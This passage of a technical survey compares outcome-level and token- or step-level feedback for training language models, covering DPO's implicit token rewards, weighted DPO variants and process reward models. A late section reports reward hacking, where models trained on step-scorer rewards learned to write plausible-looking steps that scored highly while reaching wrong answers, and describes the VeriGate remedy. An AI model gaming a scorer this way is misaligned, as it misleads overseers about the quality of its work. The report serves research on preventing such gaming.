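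They also construct a two-step problem in which total rewards are exponentially worse. The learner has to find a hidden direction $v$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. Its first action is to guess a direction $a$, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 + a \cdot v + \text{bonus}\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(1 - a \cdot v\big)$$

The product $a \cdot v$ measures how close the guess is, and the bonus is zero unless the guess is exactly right. A learner that sees both rewards can tell how close each guess was, so it needs about $d^2$ attempts. In the total, the two closeness terms cancel and leave $\frac{2}{3}$ plus a third of the bonus, so every wrong guess has the same average reward. With 100 dimensions, the construction allows around 640 million candidate directions, and a learner that sees only the total has to try them more or less one by one.

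The terms that cancel are again potential-based shaping, but here the learner can use them to decide where to search. This problem doesn't conflict with the positive result, because each policy tries a different direction, which makes coverability very poor. Step rewards overcome the poor coverage by revealing a simple pattern that the total hides. Nothing suggests that the rewards of real responses cancel this neatly.

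A much smaller example shows how a learner can cause its own lack of coverage. Step 1 always has the same reward, and step 2 is a choice between A and B.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, option A | Step 2, option B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that has only tried B gets a total of 0.39 every time, which fits both rows. If it settles on the rival explanation, it will rate B above A and never try A. One trial of A would correct the mistake, but more labels on the same behaviour will not. Chen and colleagues use this case to show that fitting a reward model first and choosing actions afterwards can fail indefinitely. Their algorithm fits rewards and values together and favours optimistic estimates, which pushes it to explore.

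Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove an exponential gap between the number of reward checks needed when only the whole response is checked and the number needed when each token is checked. The result covers models that write one token at a time, as language models do. Each prompt has a single correct response, and the outcome reward is 1 for that response and 0 for anything else. If the starting model writes the correct response with probability $\alpha$, the number of outcome-reward checks needed grows with $1/\alpha$. For a model that guesses at random among 10 tokens at each of 20 positions, $1/\alpha$ is $10^{20}$. If the model can check after every token whether the response is correct so far, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the response's length and, at worst, the size of the vocabulary.

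In their experiment, prompts with almost no initial chance of success did not improve under outcome rewards, but did improve with token-by-token checks. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports a related failure, in which training on outcomes alone made a model worse than before at abductive problems, which require inferring an explanation. Low success rates may be less of a barrier with pairwise labels, since a label can still favour the better of two wrong answers.

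### Telling which case applies

The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the data and the label.

| Result | Deciding assumption | Labels or trials needed without step feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Many routes lead to the same states, and the data cover them | Polynomial in length |
| Chen and colleagues, general case | Coverability is limited | Polynomial in length |
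| Chen and colleagues, hidden direction | Step rewards contain a pattern that cancels in the total | Exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | The starting model almost never writes the correct response | Exponential in length |
| Emadi | The outcome depends only on the final state, and later steps blur earlier differences | Exponential in distance from the end |

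Developers could check several of these assumptions. Emadi suggests estimating $\eta$ by sampling continuations from different partial texts and measuring how much the resulting states overlap. If the resulting states overlap by at least a share $\alpha$ for every pair of starting states, then $\eta$ is at most $1 - \alpha$. In the on-track example, the overlap is 7.8%, so the limit is 0.92, while the true value is 0.85. Because this is only an upper limit, it can show that outcome labels will fail but not that they will work.

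For pairwise labels, a more direct test would be to insert the same kind of fault at different points in a response and ask people to compare each faulty version with the original. If the original wins equally often wherever the fault is, then distance from the end does not make a fault harder to detect. If the original wins 90% of the time for late faults but 52% for early ones, detecting an early fault would take at least 500 labels, even with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

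Coverage is easier to examine because DPO already computes each response's log-ratio. If a response from the trained model has a log-ratio of 5, it is 148 times as likely under that model as under the reference model, which a large dataset might cover. At a log-ratio of 50, the factor is $5 \times 10^{21}$, which no dataset could cover. Grouping paraphrases of the same partial solution may help if the model continues from them in similar ways and with similar success rates, because the bound based on states and actions may then apply to the groups. If the continuations or success rates change with the wording, each text is effectively its own state, and only the much weaker guarantee for complete sequences remains.

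## Does DPO's implicit reward pick out the right tokens?

The theorems establish when labels could reveal token credit, but their assumptions are hard to check for a real language model. A more direct approach is to train a model on pairwise labels alone, compute the implicit reward of every token, and see which tokens score high or low. A few papers do this for individual responses, and their examples are mostly discouraging. Others change the DPO loss so that some tokens count more. The resulting models often win more comparisons, but this does not prove that the extra weight went to the right tokens.

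### What the token scores look like

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studies models that turn questions into database queries. It states that DPO can distribute its reward to key tokens and cites Rafailov and colleagues for this, so the source of the claim is the job-offer test.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined a held-out pair from UltraFeedback. The prompt asks the model to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. A DPO-trained model gave nearly the same reward to every token in the two responses, except for a few wrong tokens in the rejected one, including a "13", which got lower rewards. Its rewards did not reflect subtler differences.

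A second criticism is that DPO's implicit reward can favour punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues make this claim, citing *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), but that paper's main example concerns only line breaks. In a right and a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem, DPO gives high scores to line breaks and little weight to the dollar amounts that decide the result.

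These two maps are less contradictory than they look. Chen's team rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes small differences visible, so nearly uniform scores could look quite uneven.

A high score on a line break can be correct, because a token's advantage includes the effect of what it makes more likely later. Line breaks matter in a poem, for instance. But the labels for the GSM8K problem depended only on the final answer, and a line break that scores highly in both answers doesn't help distinguish them.

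A related problem occurs in code generation, where the lines after an error are often correct. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) points out that DPO gives these correct tokens negative rewards because they belong to the rejected response. Most of the code in a failed program is correct, so the model needs many other pairs to offset these negative rewards.

### Using the scores as rewards

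Chen and colleagues also tested DPO's token scores on a larger scale by using them as rewards in reinforcement learning. They compared them with a single score per response and with their own method, Q-RM, which trains a separate model to give every token a number $q_t$. Q-RM learns from the same pairs through

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar q(y_w) - \bar q(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average over a response and $\gamma$ is a constant. Unlike a DPO model, the scoring model never has to write text. All the reward models started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the model that learned from them had 3 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

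| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, PPO | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1% | 63.1% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| One score per response | 66.3% | 67.6% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| DPO's token scores | 68.7% | 68.5% | 27.4% | 26.6% |
| Q-RM's token scores | 72.2% | 72.1% | 33.0% | 34.5% |

On GSM8K, DPO's token scores were slightly more useful than a single score, but on MATH, a harder set of problems, they made no difference or made results worse. Q-RM did better with the same labels, so the pairs contained useful information that DPO had not extracted.

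DPO's scores also ranked whole GSM8K responses more accurately than Q-RM's, even though training with them produced a weaker model. Accuracy at ranking pairs of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well a method assigns credit to tokens.

### A weight for every token

Most attempts to improve DPO's token credit multiply each token's implicit reward by a weight $u_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t u_{w,t}\, \hat r_{w,t} - \sum_t u_{l,t}\, \hat r_{l,t}\Big)$$

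Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. A token with a weight of 3 has three times the usual effect on the margin and, if the weights stay fixed during the step, three times the multiplier in the gradient.

Jiang and colleagues put extra weight on the places where the two responses differ. They first ask GPT-4 to correct the rejected response, using the chosen one as a guide. The corrected version becomes the new chosen response, so the pair differs mainly where GPT-4 found a fault. Each differing token then gets the weight

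$$u_t = 1 + \min\big(1/p_t,\; \delta\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's current probability for the token and $\delta$ is a cap, which worked best at about 3. A differing token with a probability of 80% has a weight of 2.25, and one with a probability of 10% has a weight of 4. The team had noticed that the first token of a wrong passage tends to be improbable, while the tokens after it follow naturally. The formula therefore concentrates on the start of the mistake.

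The team calls the full method DPO-BMC. The table gives separate results for its two parts, measured by average accuracy on question answering and mathematics for Llama 2 7B and by AlpacaEval win rate for Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| DPO with a language model's rating of each token | 61.5% | 48.2% | 17.2% |
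| New weights only | 62.5% | 48.8% | 17.7% |
| Corrected pairs only | 63.4% | 49.1% | 20.6% |
| DPO-BMC | 65.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Correcting the pairs helped more than changing the weights. This supports the view that a model can more easily learn which tokens deserve credit when the two answers in a pair are similar, but GPT-4's corrections also add information that the original binary labels lacked.

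In the number-sorting example, DPO-BMC gave "descending order" a higher reward than DPO did and penalised the incorrect tokens more clearly. On held-out pairs, its implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher 73.60% of the time, compared with 72.19% for DPO, and the average margin rose from 0.54 to 0.74. This is modest evidence of better token credit, because it comes from one example and a 1.4-point gain in ranking accuracy.

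### How the ranking of tokens shifts

Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about the odd token scores, which they attribute to early training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and recorded token scores on 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their implicit reward. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth late in training, compared with the 20% expected if the two sets were unrelated. The ranking moved gradually towards its final order.

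This doesn't show that the final order is right, because any ranking will match its own final order by the end of training. Chen's team, like Zhao's, trained its reward models for one full pass through the data, so its line-break example is unlikely to be the result of an unfinished run.

The shifting ranking does create a problem for methods that fix the weights in advance. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets each token's weight to $u_t = f(\tilde r_t)$, where $\tilde r_t$ is the token's reward according to an existing DPO model and $f$ is a positive function. These weights stay the same while the new model changes. Se-DPO, from Zhao's team, recalculates its weights at every step.

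### How Se-DPO sets its weights

The method treats each implicit reward as a noisy measurement, $\hat r_t = r^*_t + \epsilon_t$, where $r^*_t$ is the token's true reward and the noise $\epsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent between tokens, the variance of the weighted sum is $\sum_t u_t^2 \sigma_t^2$. Zhao and colleagues minimise this while holding the total signal, $\sum_t u_t |r^*_t|$, constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2 u_t \sigma_t^2 = \lambda |r^*_t|$ for some constant $\lambda$, so

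$$u_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose three tokens have true rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, with noise variances of 1, 4 and 1. The ratios of reward to variance are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Rescaling them to average 1 gives weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The second token has the same reward as the first but a quarter of its weight, because its measurement is less reliable.

Neither quantity in the formula is observable, so the team substitutes two that are. The size of the implicit reward, $|\hat r_t|$, stands in for the size of the true reward. The entropy of the reference model stands in for the noise:

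$$H_t = -\sum_v g_t(v) \log g_t(v)$$

Here $g_t(v)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when the reference model is nearly certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. In the team's DPO run, it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's score varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. The relationship was weaker for tokens with large rewards, and dividing by an entropy near zero would produce enormous weights. A small calibration network therefore learns how to combine the two signals:

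$$\tilde u_t = f_\phi\big(|\hat r_t|,\, H_t\big), \qquad u_t = \frac{\tilde u_t}{\text{average of } \tilde u \text{ over the response}}$$

The calibration network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 65 parameters. Scaling the weights so that they average 1 stops it from shrinking them all towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO for about 4% of the steps, because the implicit rewards are close to zero at first. After that, the language model and the calibration network both train on the weighted loss. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, this added 6.85% to the training time.

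This procedure gives the network no information about which tokens a labeller cared about. It assumes that the implicit reward is evidence of the true reward, which is the claim in dispute. The noise estimate has a similar weakness. It measures how much a score changes during training, so a score that is wrong but stable would count as reliable.

### The capital of Australia again

The Canberra pair shows what such weights do. For simplicity, we make each weight proportional to the size of the token's reward and ignore the noise.

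| Token | Log-ratio | Weight | Multiplier in DPO | Multiplier with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.80 | 3.64 | 0.043 | 0.096 |
| full stop after Canberra | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Sydney | −1.80 | 3.91 | 0.043 | 0.104 |
| full stop after Sydney | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The decisive words now get several times the multiplier of the full stops. But the method strengthens whatever pattern the scores already have, so this result depends on DPO having found those words first. Plain DPO cannot distinguish the original scores from ones where "Sydney" has a log-ratio of −0.80 and the full stop after it has −1.30, and with those scores the full stop would get the larger weight, 2.83 against 1.74.

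The weights also raise the margin from 0.30 to 1.02 and lower the loss from 0.554 to 0.308 before the language model has changed, much as a larger $\beta$ would. In addition, they keep the shared opening from canceling out. "Capital" has a weight of 0.45 in the chosen response and 0.22 in the rejected one, so training pushes its probability up even though it appears in both.

Se-DPO's derivation also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues give each position its own divergence penalty $\beta_t$ and define the token's weight as $\beta/\beta_t$, so an important token has a smaller penalty and its probability can move further from the reference model's. But solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives $\beta_t$ times the log-ratio, so a smaller penalty would reduce the token's contribution to the loss, whereas Se-DPO increases it. They do acknowledge a different approximation, since the partition functions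 at each position don't cancel once the two responses diverge. The loss may still work well, but the argument for it is informal.

### What Se-DPO gains and loses

Zhao's team trained three models on about 60,000 pairs each. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they made one dataset with ArmoRM's rankings and another with rankings from PairRM, a second automatic judge. The "frozen weights" column shows a control in which they calculated the weights at the end of the initial DPO phase and then kept them fixed. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4.

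| Model and judge | Benchmark | DPO | Frozen weights | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | AlpacaEval | 41.7% | 42.3% | 43.9% | 47.2% |
| | Arena-Hard | 30.4% | 31.2% | 34.3% | 42.6% |
| | MT-Bench | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | 40.8% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 50.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.5% | 43.3% |
| | MT-Bench | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
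| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | 29.6% | 30.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
| | Arena-Hard | 23.2% | 23.8% | 25.4% | 28.8% |
| | MT-Bench | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | 40.8% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| | Arena-Hard | 26.4% | 27.3% | 30.7% | 29.6% |
| | MT-Bench | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

Se-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in every setting, by 3.2 to 12.2 points, while the frozen weights gained at most 2.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weights need to be updated as the model changes. But the control used weights frozen after about 4% of training, when the scores were least developed. Weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison. TGDPO is closer to that, and it beat the frozen weights in all eight AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard comparisons.

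For the two smaller models, Se-DPO also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the token weights may not be the only reason for those differences. The results also depended heavily on the length of the initial DPO phase. With the 3B model, Se-DPO won 28.8% of Arena-Hard comparisons when this phase lasted for 4% of training, but 22.1% without it and 22.8% when it lasted for 20%, both below plain DPO's 23.2%. If token scores simply became more accurate later in training, a longer initial phase should have done less harm.

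The drops on MT-Bench are harder to reconcile with better credit assignment. The 8B model scored 7.9 before any preference training and lower after Se-DPO in both settings. With PairRM's labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. In those last three subjects, one wrong token can ruin an answer. Without a matching breakdown for DPO, though, it isn't clear which categories caused the drop.

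### Attention from a judging model

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* takes its weights from the model's behaviour as a judge. The reference model reads both responses and answers "A" or "B" to say which is better. To produce that answer, it draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, and attention weights measure how much it draws on each one. The method, AttentionPO, takes these weights from the last layer and averages them over two rounds, with the order of the responses swapped. If $a_t$ is a token's share of the attention given to its response, the weight in the loss is

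$$u_t = |y|\, a_t$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The weights therefore average 1, as in Se-DPO. They are very uneven. In the chosen responses used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest share averaged about 9%, in responses that averaged 357 tokens.

The tokens with the highest average shares include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and the beginnings of words such as "doesn't". These could well be important, but the list favours tokens from short answers because the shares in each response add up to 100%. The only word in a one-word answer therefore has a share of 100%.

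The first two rows for each model in the next table compare AttentionPO with DPO. The last three rows are variants tested on the Instruct model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the scores are not comparable with those of Zhao's team.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
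| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, AttentionPO | 21.6% | 20.2% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| First token keeps its excess attention | 61.1% | 57.3% | 6.93 | 51.6% |
| Attention combined across all layers | 54.8% | 54.9% | 6.71 | 48.2% |
| Written importance ratings instead of attention | 58.0% | 57.8% | 6.89 | 61.4% |

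AttentionPO greatly improved the Instruct model's results on AlpacaEval and the other model's results on Arena-Hard, but helped little or not at all elsewhere.

The paper interprets a high weight as a heavier penalty for leaving the reference model, as the algebra of DPO implies. Se-DPO puts its weights in the same place in the loss but interprets them the opposite way. Both methods give important tokens a larger share of the update, but they differ on whether those tokens should have more or less freedom to leave the reference model.

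### Comparing tokens position by position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, replace the comparison between whole responses with a series of comparisons between tokens. They apply the Bradley-Terry model at each position, so the twentieth token of the chosen response competes with the twentieth token of the rejected one. Each token is judged in the context of its own preceding text. The method then matches two ratios. One is the probability that the chosen token loses divided by the probability that it wins. The other comes from the models:

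$$R_t = e^{-(\hat r_{w,t} - \hat r_{l,t})}\, z_t^{\,\beta}$$

The correction $z_t$ accounts for the two tokens following different texts. If the chosen response is already ahead, $z_t$ is below 1, and the current token gets less of the credit. One version of the method, TBPO-Q, estimates $z_t$ with a small added network. The other, TBPO-A, calculates it from divergences between the trained and reference models.

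Several loss functions can match the ratios. The one closest to DPO is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 + R_t)$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. The experiments use a more flexible function with adjustable emphasis on uncertain comparisons.

In the Canberra pair, the implicit rewards are 0.08 for "Canberra" and −0.18 for "Sydney". With $z_t$ fixed at 1, $R_t$ is 0.77 for the words and 0.96 for the full stops. The gradient at each position is proportional to $R_t/(1+R_t)$, which is 0.44 for the words and 0.49 for the full stops. Without the correction, the loss pushes the full stops apart slightly harder than the words, because their implicit rewards are closer together.

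The team proves that the method recovers the best policy at every token if preferences follow this position-by-position model. That is a demanding condition, because a rejected response may start better than the chosen one and go wrong only at the end. The model also multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the probability that one passage beats another. For two identical ten-token passages, this gives each a 0.1% chance of beating the other and leaves the remaining 99.8% unaccounted for.

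The results are nevertheless good. The figures below are averages over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| TBPO-A | 60.7% | 70.5% |
| TBPO with $z_t$ fixed at 1 | not reported | 68.4% |

On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy was 78.9% with TBPO-Q and 74.2% with DPO. In dialogue and summarisation tests, models trained with either version of TBPO had higher win rates than those trained with DPO and wrote shorter responses. About half of the gain on the six tests remained without the correction that keeps a token from being credited for what came before it.

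### What a higher win rate proves

Se-DPO concentrates the update on tokens that already have large rewards, while TokenRatio without its correction spreads the update out and makes it largest where the tokens are least separated. Both beat DPO, so for at least one of them, some of the gain must come from something other than finding the tokens that mattered.

The AttentionPO variants support the same conclusion. The first token of a response receives about 8% of the attention regardless of which token it is, and the method normally resets its weight to the average. Without this reset, a mostly irrelevant token gets around 30 times the average weight, yet the AlpacaEval results hardly changed. Weights from the first layer also worked better than weights from the middle layers. At the first layer, the model has not yet combined a word with its context, so the attention cannot reflect whether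 a claim is true. In the DPO-BMC experiments, by contrast, a language model rated each token by how much it improved or harmed the response, and these apparently well-targeted weights helped very little.

Regularisation is one alternative explanation for the benefit of uneven weights. The weights change the size of the margin, how fast the loss falls and how far the model moves from its reference, so tuning $\beta$ or the learning rate in plain DPO might give part of the same benefit.

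Length is another possible explanation, though its effect varies. With the 8B model and ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's AlpacaEval responses were 21% longer than DPO's, but correcting for length reduced Se-DPO's lead only from 9.8 points to 9.2. DPO-BMC's responses were 25% shorter than DPO's. TokenRatio's loss stops at the end of the shorter response, so it doesn't reward the extra tokens when the chosen response is longer. That alone could make a model more concise.

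Randomly shuffling each response's weights among its tokens would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the weights' average and spread but remove any information about location. If a method still had most of its gain after shuffling, better credit assignment would not explain that part of the gain. The same test would work for newer methods such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which adds an estimate of each token's risk to the DPO loss.

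### A test with planted errors

Even that control would measure token credit indirectly. A localisation test would measure it directly by planting errors at known positions and checking whether the implicit reward finds them. It would turn the job-offer test into a count:

1. Collect several hundred good responses that the model did not train on, and change one fact, number or step in each.
2. Compute the implicit reward of every token in the altered response and rank the tokens from lowest to highest.
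3. Record how often the planted error comes first (Hit@1) or among the lowest $k$ tokens (Hit@$k$).

In a 200-token response, random guessing would give a Hit@1 of 0.5% and a Hit@5 of 2.5%. With 400 planted errors, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The test should include harmless substitutions that are as surprising as the errors, because a word might get a low reward just for being unexpected. It should also include a model trained on the same pairs with randomly swapped labels. If that model found the errors equally well, the ability would not have come from the preferences. Errors should vary in position and kind, since a wrong salary is easier to spot than a faulty inference. The text after an error also needs care, because a sentence that was correct in the original may now contradict the altered one and deserve a low score too.

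No published study seems to have run this test on the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) came closest in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a critic, a separate model that scores each token of a solution. Its positive examples were expert solutions and model solutions that reached the same answer. Its negative examples were solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted. Nobody labelled individual steps, yet the critic located errors with up to 86.1% accuracy. This supports the idea that labels on whole solutions can teach a model where mistakes are. But the critic had seen inserted errors in training, which makes its task easier than a DPO model's.

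The same experiments show that detailed scores don't always make good rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K when it learned from a critic trained to score only the last token of each solution, but 38.4% when the critic was trained to score every token. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. A method could therefore do well on a localisation test and still produce a weaker model, or the reverse.

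*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) ran a similar check on Sudoku, where wrong cells are easy to identify. Its critic was trained only on a reward for the whole solution, but the critic's scores contained information about which cells were wrong and changed when the researchers corrupted a particular cell. The paper distinguishes this sensitivity from full token credit. One wrong cell spoils a Sudoku, but one right cell cannot solve it, so locating the wrong cells helps a critic predict the reward. Most comparisons between chat responses follow no such rule, and a labeller may prefer an answer that contains an error because the rest of it is more useful.

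## Do labels on steps and spans work better than labels on whole responses?

Because DPO's token scores may be unreliable, some researchers ask people or stronger models to judge the parts of a response separately. These judgements give a model information that whole-response labels lack. Others keep a single judgement of the whole response and look for a better way to divide it among sentences or tokens. This adds no new judgement, but it can make learning faster or steadier.

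### Step labels in mathematics

The best-known comparison comes from Lightman and colleagues, who used their 800,000 step labels to train a step scorer, usually called a process reward model. After each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. The team trained a second scorer only on whether final answers were right. They then used a model based on GPT-4 to generate many solutions to each test problem, selected the solution each scorer rated highest, and checked its final answer.

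The step scorer's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 problems held out from MATH, a set of competition problems, and it beat the outcome scorer however many solutions there were to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step scorer's picks were right 72.9% of the time, the outcome scorer's 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

These two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a matched test with smaller models. The large step scorer replaced the labellers and labelled the same solutions in two ways, either step by step up to the first error or as a whole. Scorers trained on the step labels picked better solutions than those trained on whole-solution labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Both sets of labels came from the same scorer and covered the same solutions, so the advantage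 must have come from marking where the first error was. If that error is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location carries 3.3 bits of information, while a whole-solution label carries at most 1.

Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that step and outcome labels led to similar accuracy on easier, school-level problems. Lightman's team attribute the difference between that result and their own to scale. In their data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels worked better than outcome labels as their number grew. But their experiments only tested how well a scorer chooses among finished solutions, and did not use the scores to train a model to write better ones.

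Step labels take a lot of work to collect. People had to label nearly 11 steps per solution, whereas a program can check a final answer with almost no human effort. Lightman's team argue that the two kinds of label would take similar effort in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, because a person has to find a mistake in a solution before calling it wrong. They also saved effort by showing labellers the wrong solutions that the current scorer rated most highly. In a simulation with the smaller models, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

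People also disagree about which step failed. Before joining the main project, labellers had to match the researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time on 30 screening problems, so an accepted labeller could have disagreed with the researchers up to a quarter of the time.

### Marking errors in ordinary text

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, but most text does not. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers highlighted the errors in paragraph-length answers to factual questions. They marked irrelevant or repetitive text, claims that the reference passages did not support, and missing information.

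Two people marked errors in the same 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. The team therefore labelled factual errors by sentence, irrelevance by sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) and missing information by whole answer. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During training, PPO applies each reward at the end of the piece of text it concerns. For example, a relevant but false sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for accuracy.

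The same workers also compared four answers to each question in pairs, making six comparisons per question. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, so the finer feedback was no more expensive here. At the 0.19 bits per label estimated earlier, six comparisons provide about 1.1 bits in total.

The finer labels were also easier to learn from. The reward model for missing information ranked pairs correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preferences. The team then trained T5-large, an older and fairly small language model, with each kind of feedback on about 2,800 questions. Human judges found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the answers of the model trained on marked errors. Its answers were more complete than the other model's in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. Judges preferred its answers overall in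 30.5% of comparisons and the other model's in 24.5%. On 200 test questions, that lead is 12 answers and could easily be chance.

Training on separate labels requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter but also less complete and less factual. Without the relevance reward, the model copied so much from the passages that its answers became 76% longer.

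### From human labels to machine labels

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) identifies annotation cost as the main obstacle to extending this work. Machines have since taken over much of the labelling. Math-Shepherd's method of sampling continuations from each step is cheap but noisy. If three of eight continuations correct a faulty step and reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.375 even though it is wrong. The 2026 paper also reports that asking a language model to judge the steps produces better training data than sampling.

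*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that automatic labels can still be less reliable than judgements by people or language models, but that keeping only the labels on which several methods agree helps. The step scorer can also use its own confidence to correct doubtful labels during training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that this improved step judgements by up to 27 points in F1, a score that reflects both missed errors and false alarms.

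PRIME needs no step labels because it derives step rewards from outcome labels, much as Yuan's team did. It also keeps updating the reward model as the language model changes. Other scorers, such as ThinkPRM, write out their reasoning before judging a step. Researchers can compare all of these methods on shared tests such as ProcessBench, which *Recycling Failures* (2026) lists among the newer diagnostic tools.

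### When a model exploits the step scorer

Errors in a step scorer do more damage once a language model trains on its scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the model may learn to write steps that sound correct while becoming less reliable. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this in Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics. When they replaced the final-answer check with the product of the step scores, the scores rose quickly on hard problems, but the share of correct answers barely changed. One highly scored response worked through a geometry problem in neat numbered steps but reached the wrong answer.

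Their remedy builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt. Each response gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Every token in the response shares this number. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens 66% of the time. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH.

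VeriGate consults the step scorer only in that case. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the outcome check alone determines the update, as in GRPO. If all fail, the method adds up the step scores from each step to the end of the solution:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. Only differences within the group count, so a habit that raises every total by the same amount brings no benefit. But the sum gives early steps more credit than equally good later ones. For example, five steps that each score 0.8 have totals of 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8.

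The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, calculated from the team's separate results.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always on | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always on | 21.7% |
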